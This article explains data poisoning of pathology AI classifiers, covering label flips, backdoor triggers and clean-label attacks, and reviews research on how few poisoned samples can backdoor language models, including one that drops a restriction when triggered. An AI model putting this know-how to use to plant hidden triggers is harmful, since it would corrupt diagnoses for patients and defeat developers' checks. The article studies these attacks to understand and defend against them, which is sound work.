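# Data poisoning of clinical pathology AI: how a few mislabeled samples can shift a classification threshold

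## How a pathology classifier gets its labels, scores and threshold

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes the errors an attacker wants. Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue, and some now use software that analyzes digital scans of the tissue and flags those that look suspicious for cancer. The software learns from older slides, each with a diagnosis, called its label. Wrong labels, whether planted or accidental, can change which new cases the software flags. Borderline cases are most at risk, because a small change in the software's output can turn a positive result into a negative one.

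A prominent claim about data poisoning is that the number of poisoned samples determines whether an attack works, while their share of the training data hardly matters. Whether this holds for pathology depends on what the attacker alters and at which stage of building the model the altered data are used.

### From biopsy to result

A doctor who suspects that a man has prostate cancer may remove a few thin cores of tissue with a needle. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a laboratory then prepares the tissue. Technicians fix it in a formaldehyde solution, embed it in paraffin wax, cut sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimeter thick and stain them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which color the cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, which for a large sample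 can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and exceed 10 gigabytes.

A digitized slide is too large for a typical neural network to process at once, so software cuts the image into small square tiles. In *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides*, Neto, Montezuma and colleagues (2024) cut 10,496 slides into more than 13 million tiles, or roughly 1,300 per slide.

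In the design that Dammak and colleagues describe as typical, a large network called an encoder then converts each tile into a list of numbers that summarizes its appearance. Someone else has usually trained the encoder in advance on many pathology images. A much smaller network, the slide-level classifier, combines all the lists into a single score between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability of disease.

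Many classifiers do the combining with a method known as attention. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the encoder's lists. The classifier gives each tile a weight a, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes a weighted average:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training determines w, a list of numbers, b, a single number, and the rule that sets the tile weights. The second formula converts any value to a number between 0 and 1. A few tumor tiles among a thousand normal ones can dominate the score if their weights are large enough. Neto and colleagues use a simpler rule that gives the slide the grade of its worst tile.

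The software reports a slide as positive if its score is above a set value, called the operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a slide that scores 0.53 is positive and one that scores 0.47 is negative, even though the two may look almost the same under a microscope.

Paige Prostate, a commercial product for prostate biopsies authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a yes-or-no output "based on a pre-defined threshold on the neural network output", according to the FDA's decision summary, reposted by Innolitics. For a positive slide, the software also marks the one spot most likely to be cancer. The pathologist reads the slide first, then sees the software's output and makes the final diagnosis. If the software misses a cancer, the pathologist can still diagnose it but loses a prompt to look again. That prompt matters most when the pathologist also missed the cancer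 on the first read.

### What each stage learns from

Developers use different data at different stages, and wrong labels do different damage in each.

| Stage | What it changes | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the encoder | The encoder's internal numbers (its weights) | Very many tile images, usually without any diagnosis |
| Training the classifier | The classifier's weights | Training slides, each with a label |
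| Fine-tuning | The weights of a model that already works, sometimes including the encoder's | A smaller set of labeled slides, often newer or from one hospital |
| Threshold selection | Only the cutoff | Scores and labels of "tuning" slides kept out of training |
| Testing | Nothing | Labeled slides that no earlier stage used |

During training, the computer scores a slide, compares the score with the slide's label (1 for disease, 0 for none) and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It repeats this many times for every training slide. The label is the only standard for these adjustments, whether or not it correctly describes the patient's tissue. A slide that contributes 1,300 tiles still has only one label, so a wrong label shifts the weights in the wrong direction for all of that tissue.

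To set the threshold, developers choose a target sensitivity, which is the share of diseased cases that the software calls positive. Suppose they want 95% and the tuning set holds 100 cancer slides. They rank the 100 scores from highest to lowest and place the threshold just under the 95th, at 0.41, say. They then use the benign slides to check the specificity at that threshold, which is the share of healthy cases called negative. If too many benign slides score above 0.41, they have to accept a lower sensitivity or improve the model.

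Bad labels can therefore change a borderline patient's result in two ways. In the training set, they change the scores while the cutoff stays at 0.41, and in the tuning set, they move the cutoff without changing the scores. Both are threshold shifts, meaning changes in which borderline cases the software classifies as positive, but the size of the shift is calculated differently for each. Wrong diagnoses cannot harm the encoder if it was trained without diagnoses, though altered images could.

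The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)* for Paige Prostate lists 33,543 training slides and 5,598 tuning slides, and says no patient's slides appear in more than one of the development sets. This separation is good practice because a model can otherwise score well on a test by having seen the same patient before. It offers less protection against bad labels, because the labels in all the development sets came from reports of diagnoses made by one hospital's pathologists. If those pathologists shared a habit, such as calling a certain borderline pattern benign, it would affect both the training and test labels, and the model would score better on the test by copying it.

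### Where the labels come from

The most careful labels are outlines that a pathologist draws around the tumor on the scan, but they also take the most time. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) estimate that analyzing a whole slide takes about half an hour, while taking a diagnosis from the written report takes 30 seconds to a minute. Most developers of slide-level classifiers use the report. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2023), a briefing by NICE, which assesses medical technology for the health service in England, describes software that learned from thousands of slides and their clinical reports without any outlines.

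A correct report can still give a slide the wrong label, because pathologists write reports about patients or tissue blocks, and one block can yield several slides. Dammak and colleagues warn that the diagnosis on file may rest on a different block from the one in the scan, so a slide of entirely normal tissue can enter the training set as "cancer". They also warn against copying a slide's label onto each of its tiles, since most of the tissue on a cancer slide may be healthy. The usual remedy is multiple instance learning, a family of methods, including attention-based ones, that treat the slide as a bag of tiles and apply the label only to the bag.

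Software that extracts labels from reports also makes mistakes. Marini and colleagues tested one such program on reports from an Italian and a Dutch hospital, after translating them into English. At the Dutch hospital a report could cover several slides, so the researchers first had to split the text and match each part to its image. Among 6,555 colon slides used for training, the program found adenocarcinoma, the common form of colon cancer, in 1,159. The manual labels, which served as the truth, had it in 1,259, so at least 100 cancer slides, about 8%, had lost their cancer label. For celiac disease, an immune disorder of the gut, the program found 264 cases and the manual labels had 284. These errors were unintentional, but for both diseases they leaned toward missed cases, as they would if an attacker wanted the classifier to miss cancers.

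Some developers label their training data with patient outcomes instead of pathologists' opinions. According to the FDA, the training data for ArteraAI Prostate, which predicts how a prostate cancer will develop, included 1,133 cases of distant metastasis and 931 deaths from the disease. These labels do not depend on how anyone read a borderline slide, but they rely on follow-up records, and a patient whose metastasis or death is missing from those records can be mislabeled as a healthy survivor.

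The last source of labels is corrections to a model's output. Dammak and colleagues describe systems in which a model drafts the outlines, a pathologist corrects them, and the corrected outlines go into the next round of training. Neto and colleagues built a prototype that lets users agree or disagree with each result, and developers can use that feedback in later versions. In principle, anyone who can enter corrections could enter incorrect labels.

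Paige Prostate does not have this opening, because it stayed locked at version 2.1.501 after authorization and use in the clinic does not retrain it. By contrast, when the FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast in May 2026, it also authorized a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a manufacturer make changes described in advance without a new application. Such a plan can include retraining, but does not have to.

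Neto and colleagues also show how many wrong labels can remain after a careful process. One of three pathologists classified each slide and compared the result with the original report, and another pathologist decided when the two differed. On a test set of 900 slides labeled this way, the model appeared to make 81 errors. The pathologists reviewed those 81 slides blind and found that the model had been right on 22 of them. Correcting the labels raised the model's accuracy from 91.0% to 93.4%. So at least 2.4% of the test labels had been wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the review covered only slides where the model and label disagreed, so it would have missed any where both were wrong in the same way.

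### How much pathologists disagree

All of this assumes that each slide has a correct label. That is true for clear cases, but the evidence is less reassuring for borderline ones, which affects whether anyone could recognize a planted label.

Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, collected 792 skin lesions that doctors at eight German university hospitals suspected were melanoma. Eight expert pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, independently reviewed every case using the scanned slide and clinical details. Each chose between invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (confined to the top layer of the skin), nevus (an ordinary mole) and other diagnoses. All eight agreed in 424 cases, or 53.5%. At least five agreed in 90.9%, and the most experienced pathologist alone decided the remaining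 72 cases.

Agreement was very uneven. Of the 73 lesions with a final label of non-invasive melanoma, only 10 had a unanimous verdict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.70 overall and 0.43 for this group. On the same 792 slides, one expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of the lesions (about 37) and another in 18.6% (about 147).

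The researchers then compared the panel's verdicts with the local pathologists' routine diagnoses, which a developer would normally use as labels. The two differed in 118 cases (14.9%). In 33 of these, the disagreement was only over whether a melanoma was invasive, which would not change the label for a classifier that only separates melanoma from everything else. But in at least 56 cases, about 7% of all the lesions, one diagnosis was melanoma and the other was not.

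The local diagnosis differed from the panel's much more often when the panel was not unanimous. It differed in 11 of the 424 unanimous cases (2.6%) and in 107 of the other 368 (29%). If an auditor shows experts a training slide that is a clear case and they reject its label, the mismatch is unusual and worth an inquiry. In cases where the experts also disagree among themselves, about three in ten labels will be mismatched without any attack.

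Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new imaging method, cites figures for pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice, six months apart. They agreed with their first diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and only 53% of cases of atypia, a benign but suspicious change. For atypia, then, a second opinion from the same person is not much of a check. Disagreement can be even higher in referred cases. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that specialists at a melanoma unit changed the diagnosis in 68 of 121 lesions, though a specialist unit's cases are not representative of routine work.

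Label errors that mostly go in one direction are a reason to investigate, but they do not show that someone planted them. Honest mistakes should be more evenly split than planted ones, yet honest labeling can also be skewed. In the melanoma panel, one pathologist called non-invasive melanoma four times as often as a colleague, and the software of Marini and colleagues also produced labels skewed in one direction.

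### Label flips, backdoors and clean-label poisoning

An attacker who wants to corrupt a classifier through its data can change the labels, the images or both.

A **label flip** changes a slide's label but not its image. For example, a slide shows non-invasive melanoma, but the database entry reads "nevus". The model then learns that this kind of tissue is harmless, and any future patient whose slide looks similar may receive a lower score, without any special signal in the image. Label flips resemble ordinary errors more than other forms of poisoning do, because a tired pathologist or a faulty extraction program can produce the same record.

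A **backdoor** is a learned behavior that appears only when the image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose some cancer slides in the training set carry a small mark of an unusual color, and all of these marked slides are labeled "benign". A model trained on them can learn to classify slides with the mark as benign. It performs normally on slides without the mark, so it can pass an ordinary test, but it classifies a cancer slide with the mark as negative. A backdoor attack needs the trigger to be present at diagnosis, while a label flip does not. This difference greatly affects how many poisoned samples an attack needs.

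In **clean-label poisoning**, the attacker alters training images but every label is correct, so a pathologist who rechecked the diagnoses would find no errors. For example, an attacker could add a faint artificial texture to scans of benign colon slides. The model may learn to associate the texture with benign tissue, and could then score a cancer slide with the same texture too low. This example is also a backdoor attack, with the texture as its trigger. An attack can be both because "clean-label" describes the training data and "backdoor" describes what the model does after training.

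Poisoning puts a false association into the model's weights during training, and from then on the error looks like any other output. Tampering with a patient's scan just before the software analyzes it can change that patient's result, but it leaves the model intact, and the next patient gets a correct score. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A backdoor combines the two, because the attacker first corrupts the training data and the trigger must later appear in the patient's scan.

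Abtahi and colleagues also consider an attacker who has access only to data handled in a normal job, not to the model's code or the computers that train it. They list pathology staff, radiology technicians, clinical data analysts and research coordinators as examples. It is plausible enough that such an insider could flip labels, because many people and programs handle a diagnosis between the microscope and the training set.

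### Whether it has happened

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and used them to build eight attack scenarios for health care. In one, a compromised hospital corrupts a pathology classifier that several hospitals train together without pooling their slides, and the classifier then misreads rare cancers. The researchers describe all eight scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They rate their confidence as "medium" in five scenarios, including the pathology one, and "low" in the other three. "Medium" means that similar studies in related fields support the scenario. They reserve "high" for direct support from experiments relevant to health care, and give it to none of the eight. Their opening story, about a hospital network whose software misses early lung cancers for years, is also hypothetical.

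Their analysis therefore does not show whether anyone has poisoned a pathology model in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would commonly need 6 to 12 months to detect an attack, and sometimes years. Disagreement among pathologists makes such slow detection plausible, but the estimate comes from the same modeling as the scenarios, and there is no real case to check it against. Nor is the difficulty of detecting an attack evidence that one has happened. The evidence for concern comes from laboratory experiments, the most striking of which used language models.

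## The case that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough

If a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough to compromise a model, a large dataset protects it less than most people would expect. They would expect the harm to depend on the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned samples divided by all training samples. An attacker who plants 250 wrong examples poisons 2.5% of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a set of a million. If the rate determined the harm, the attacker would need 100 times as many poisoned samples to do the same damage to the larger set.

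The rival claim is that an attack's success depends on the poisoned count, the absolute number of poisoned samples. This claim is strongest for backdoors. Once the data contain a few hundred samples that link a distinctive trigger to a wrong behavior, the model learns the link, and adding clean data does little to prevent it. If that is right, large datasets may even be easier to poison than small ones, because they draw on more sources and the attacker needs no more poisoned samples.

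### 250 documents among billions of words

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents.

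The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and did each run three times with different random seeds.

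The poisoned documents contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with this backdoor produces gibberish when the trigger appears in its input. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

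The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The table shows how small a share that was for models trained on the standard amount of text. Souly and colleagues give the first and last percentages, and the other two come from the same calculation.

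| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on all of them. The backdoor also emerged after a similar fraction of each model's training. At any given fraction, the models had read the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all the models overlapped throughout training.

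The models grew along with the datasets, which is a possible confound. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, and this might have offset the dilution for the 13-billion-parameter model. The runs with half and double the data partly address this, since they vary the clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. Better evidence comes from experiments that varied the data much more while keeping the model the same.

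### Changing the share while the model stays the same

In one of these experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an openly available language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched language.

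When 0.1% of the training samples are poisoned, a model has to train on 50 times as much data as at 5% for that data to include the same number of poisoned samples. But attacks succeeded at similar rates on models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, regardless of the percentage poisoned.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger would make it drop a restriction it otherwise followed. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed. They repeated the language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset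 and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The title of the paper says "near-constant" because dataset size did have a slight effect in fine-tuning. The researchers searched for a simple formula to describe the Llama results and arrived at

success rate = 0.86 × n^−(0.86^k)

where n is the total number of samples and k is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned sample shrinks the exponent on n by 14%, so dataset size soon stops mattering. To keep the success rate the same as n grows, 0.86^k has to shrink as fast as the logarithm of n grows. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples multiplies that logarithm by 1.67, and it takes only 3.4 more poisoned samples to cancel this out.

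For the Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues searched for a formula to fit their results and found one that does not include dataset size. They caution that many formulas fit about equally well, and that the one they found depends on which mathematical operations they let the search use, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a law.

### Why clean data does not dilute a trigger

The basic explanation is that the trigger does not occur in clean data, so no clean sample contradicts what the poisoned samples teach about it. A toy version of a pathology classifier shows how this works. Let m stand for everything the classifier computes from the tissue on a slide, and let t be 1 if the slide carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. The score is then

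score = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + v·t))

where v is the weight the classifier gives to the trigger. Before any poisoning, v is 0. After each training slide, the standard learning rule changes v by

change in v = −η × (score − label) × t

where η, the learning rate, sets how large each adjustment is. On a clean slide t is 0, so the change is exactly 0. A million clean slides leave v where it was, just as a thousand do.

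Suppose a poisoned slide shows cancer, carries the trigger and is labeled "benign" (0). If m is 3, the score starts at 0.95, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the first such slide lowers v by 0.095. If m stays at 3, about 40 of these updates push v below −3, regardless of the number of clean slides. Any similar cancer slide with the trigger then scores under 0.50, while the same slide without the trigger still scores 0.95.

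In practice a poisoned slide also lowers m, because it trains the classifier to treat tumor tissue as benign, but the clean cancer slides raise m again. So in this toy model, plenty of clean data helps confine the damage to slides with the trigger, which is what a backdoor attacker wants. A plain label flip has no trigger, so the clean slides counteract it directly.

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. A gradient step is one update of the model's weights, usually made after it processes a batch of samples. A hundred poisoned samples therefore contribute to only one step if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred steps if they are spread over a hundred batches. This would explain an exception in the Pythia runs, where the attack needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely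 into batches. The researchers leave the hypothesis for others to test and do not expect such dense batches in realistic attacks.

Another of their experiments suggests that the number of steps needed is not fixed either. They took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training and trained it on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. At all three stages, four batches were enough for a high success rate, which is good evidence that earlier clean training gives no immunity. But each batch held 1,024 samples, so the attack used about 4,100 poisoned samples in four steps, which is very different from scattering 250 documents through a full training run.

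The required count also depends on settings the developer chooses. When the researchers raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned samples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Similarly, doubling η in the toy model roughly halves the number of updates needed. So "constant" means that the count stays about the same as the dataset grows, provided the training method does not change. There is no reason to expect the number 250 to apply to another kind of model.

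The toy model also assumes that the developer trains on the whole dataset, however large it is. If the developer instead stops after a fixed number of steps, training on a dataset ten times larger would include only a tenth as many poisoned samples, so dilution would protect the model.

### Clean training can wear a backdoor down

Real backdoors fade with further clean training, whereas in the toy model they last forever because later clean slides never change v. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps, the success rate slowly fell. With Llama, they put the poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, and the success rate was close to zero by 100,000 clean samples.

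A backdoor probably fades once the poisoned samples stop because a real network stores the link between trigger and response in weights it also uses for everything else, not in a separate weight, and ordinary training keeps adjusting those shared weights. Poisoned samples renew the link only while they are still mixed into the data. How fast the link fades is unclear. Three Pythia backdoors that all began with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds, and the researchers decline to draw a rule from three cases.

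Training aimed at the bad behavior worked faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English, without the trigger, cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate almost to zero for Pythia. A developer unaware of the backdoor would not know which behavior to correct, although routine fine-tuning might happen to cover it.

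These results limit how widely the main finding applies. Developers usually put a language model through several more rounds of training before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted in the first round survives realistic versions of the later ones. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They also tested only a few simple behaviors, and more complicated ones might take more poisoned samples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none of their experiments involved images.

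### What later studies found

At least one further set of fine-tuning experiments supports the finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. Across 161 runs, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) found that success depended on the number rather than the share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned samples.

Theory gives weaker support than it first appears to. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. They asked how strong a trigger has to be (how visible, in an image) when a given fraction of one class's training samples carries it along with a wrong label. The answer depends on whether the model does feature learning, meaning that it adapts its internal representation to the data, as modern networks do. Writing π for the poisoned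 fraction, they found

without feature learning: required strength ∝ π^(−1/2)

with feature learning: required strength ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the first kind of model needs a trigger 10 times stronger, and the second needs one only about 3.2 times stronger. The second kind learns features, so it builds a detector for the trigger. The detector's response grows with the square of the trigger's strength, and training makes the detector more sensitive in proportion to that square. The push toward the wrong answer therefore grows with the fourth power of the strength, compared with the square in a model without a detector.

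They checked the formulas on simplified versions of three standard image collections. On handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. Accuracy on clean images barely changed in either case.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned samples. It explains why dilution protects so little, but not why dilution would have no effect. If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the clean data grow a hundredfold, the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of about 100, and by their formula the trigger must become about three times stronger. Souly and colleagues kept the same kind of trigger while the poisoned fraction fell more than twentyfold, and found no need for a stronger one.

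The discrepancy probably comes from different assumptions about clean data. In the toy classifier above, clean slides contain none of the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean samples vary at random in every direction, including the trigger's, so many of them contain a faint accidental version of the trigger with a correct label, and these samples weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. A rare phrase in text or an ink mark in a color that no laboratory uses is close to the toy case. A slight change in stain is closer to Seddik and Seddik's model, because stain already varies between laboratories. For pathology, the fixed-count argument should therefore be strongest for triggers that look like nothing else in the data.

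Other theoretical papers also treat the poisoned fraction, or the trigger itself, as important. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates damage to the poisoned fraction, and the relationship changes between training regimes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) examines why, in simpler, linear-type models, a stronger trigger in the training data need not make a stronger attack. Samples with a stronger trigger may be so easy to classify that they have little influence on the model's weights.

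Experiments on small images also show that triggers are effective, but they don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters, because no poisoning rate tested was low enough to make the triggers fail. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in models that classified handwritten digits or clothing worked at least 96.7% of the time at every rate. The largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, in a run with 20% of the data poisoned. Label flips, by contrast, visibly reduced accuracy.

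Two studies of language models suggest that clean data can affect poisoning, though they found opposite effects. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), mixing in clean data could weaken an attack if the defender had enough trusted data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones could strengthen the effect. The runs with more clean examples also used more training steps, so dataset size was not the only difference between them.

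The kind of clean data also mattered. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model trained on 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples learned the unwanted trait when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, but almost never did when the clean examples were general instructions. The number and share of poisoned examples were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference.

### Carrying the claim into health care

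Abtahi and colleagues conclude from a review of 41 studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of 60% or more, and that the number of poisoned samples matters rather than their proportion of the training set. For convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition model, they say an attacker needs roughly 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the training set holds 10,000 images or a million. That estimate rests mostly on general image benchmarks rather than pathology slides.

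Abtahi and colleagues ran no experiments, so their conclusion can be no stronger than the studies they cite, and they cite some of those studies loosely. In their summary table, the entry for language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters cites a 2023 paper on instruction tuning by Wan and colleagues and gives a dataset size of 1 to 100 million tokens. That range of model sizes matches the experiments by Souly and colleagues, who used 6 to 260 billion tokens and measured the main attack by perplexity, not by a percentage of successes. Abtahi and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues elsewhere for the claim that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough, so the mismatch doesn't undermine that claim, but readers should not treat the table's ranges as measurements from a single, comparable set of experiments.

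Abtahi was more cautious in an interview published by his university, Karolinska Institutet (*AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability*, 2026). He said that an attack's success "can depend more on" the absolute number of poisoned samples than on their fraction, and that 100 to 500 samples can be enough "in some settings". This wording fits the evidence better than the paper's unqualified claim.

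Training typically runs for three to five epochs, or complete passes through the training data, so 250 poisoned samples expose the model to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times. Abtahi and colleagues argue that this is enough to embed the backdoor, however much clean data there is.

However, the model also sees every clean sample three to five times, so repetition doesn't change the poisoned share of its training exposures. Over five epochs, 250 poisoned images produce 1,250 exposures, alongside 50,000 clean exposures if the dataset has 10,000 clean images, or 5 million if it has a million. If clean samples could cancel poisoned ones, they would do so just as well after five epochs as after one.

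In the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, the models went through the data only once, and the number of poisoned samples still mattered far more than their share of the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages after seeing 50 to 90 poisoned samples once each, far fewer than 750 exposures.

Repetition may still help an attacker. In the toy classifier, a poisoned slide that appears in five epochs moves v about five times as often, so the attacker would need fewer distinct slides. But the argument also depends on the premise that clean samples do not counteract the poisoned ones. This premise, not repetition, makes the result independent of dataset size. Abtahi and colleagues omit it, so their explanation seems to cover any kind of poisoning.

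Even for backdoors, the numbers do not transfer easily to pathology. The Paige Prostate software was trained on 33,543 slides, so 250 slides would be about 0.75% of them, more than 4,000 times the poisoned share in the largest model of Souly and colleagues. An attack with 250 slides might work even if success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of samples, so a success would be weak evidence for either view. It is also unclear what should count as one sample. A classifier trained on whole slides may update once per slide, while one trained on tiles updates many times.

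The missing premise matters most in the scenarios that have no artificial trigger. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million chest images so that a model misses pneumonia in patients from particular demographic groups. Abtahi and colleagues measure success as the share of triggered inputs on which the model misbehaves, so here the patient's group has to serve as the trigger. But the clean data already include patients from that group. If they account for 10% of the million images and 5% of them have pneumonia, the model trains on 5,000 correctly labeled pneumonia cases from the group, or 20 for every one of the 250 poisoned images. Doubling the dataset would raise that to 40. Unless the poisoned images also share some mark that the clean ones lack, the clean images contradict them, and dilution could again weaken the attack.

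## The case that the share of bad labels decides

When there is no trigger, correct labels on similar slides weaken the effect of a wrong one, as in the pneumonia scenario. On this view, the damage depends on the proportion of wrong labels, so nobody can predict it from their number alone.

The toy classifier shows why. Each training slide changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. Take a group of cancer slides that look so alike that the classifier gives them all the same score, s. Suppose c of them have the correct label (1) and f have a flipped label (0). The score stops moving when the upward and downward pushes cancel:

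c × (1 − s) = f × s, so s = c / (c + f)

The score settles at the share of correct labels in the group, so doubling both the flips and the correct labels does not change it. With 250 flips and 5,000 correct labels, the score is 0.95. With 250 flips and only 200 correct labels, it is 0.44, and with a threshold of 0.50 the classifier would miss all of these cancers.

The share of bad labels that matters is the share among similar slides, which can be very different from the share in the whole dataset. A backdoor is the extreme case, because the trigger creates a group of slides with no correct labels, so c is 0.

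### Why random errors can leave the boundary in place

Let η be the true probability that a slide with a given appearance shows disease. The classifier that makes the fewest errors calls the slide positive whenever η is at least 0.5. Statisticians call this ideal rule the Bayes classifier. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) uses the term "homogeneous noise" for the simplest kind of label error, in which every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong, whatever the slide shows. The probability that the slide has the label "disease" is then

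(1 − ρ) × η + ρ × (1 − η) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × η

If 10% of labels are wrong, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, 0.6 becomes 0.58, and 0.4 becomes 0.42. Every value moves toward 0.5 but none crosses it, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. This holds for any error rate below 50%. At exactly 50% the labels are coin tosses, and the classifier has nothing to learn from. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. (At a cutoff other than 0.5 the squeezed scores can change some results, although their order stays the same.)

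Dataset size matters in practice because label noise shrinks real differences, which makes them harder to detect. For slides near the boundary, a classifier needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels to learn as well as it would without noise, where ρ is the noise rate. It needs 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A large dataset should therefore withstand a higher share of random errors than a small one.

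The argument fails when errors go mostly in one direction. Suppose 20% of diseased slides are labeled benign and every healthy slide is labeled correctly. If a slide's true probability of disease is η, its probability of a "disease" label is 0.8 × η, which reaches 0.5 only when η is 0.625. The classifier therefore learns to call slides with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.625 negative. Given more data with the same errors, it learns the same wrong boundary more precisely.

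It also fails when some kinds of slide are mislabeled more often than others. If a laboratory mislabels 60% of slides showing one rare variant and 1% of everything else, the overall error rate is barely above 1%, but most labels for the variant are wrong.

A developer who knew the error rates could correct for them. Without that knowledge, according to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), the best rule can be recovered only in problems with two equally common classes. In the example of one-sided errors, if half of all slides truly show disease, the errors reduce the share labeled "disease" to 40%. A slide whose true probability of disease is 0.5 also has a 0.4 probability of being labeled "disease", so the developer can use the share of "disease" labels as the cutoff. This does not work if the true share of disease is unknown or far from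 half, and most pathology datasets are not balanced. In the celiac disease data from Marini and colleagues, 284 of 1,499 training slides showed the disease.

### Random flips in hospital records

Experiments with random flips mostly agree with the theory. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of security risks in health care AI, ran one on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They trained six kinds of models to predict from a patient's first 48 hours whether the patient would die in intensive care. They flipped between 1% and 50% of the training labels at random, repeated each trial five times and reported the accuracy on test data:

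| Model | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.115 |
| Logistic regression | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.837 | 0.191 |
| Decision tree | 0.865 | 0.776 | 0.628 | 0.482 |
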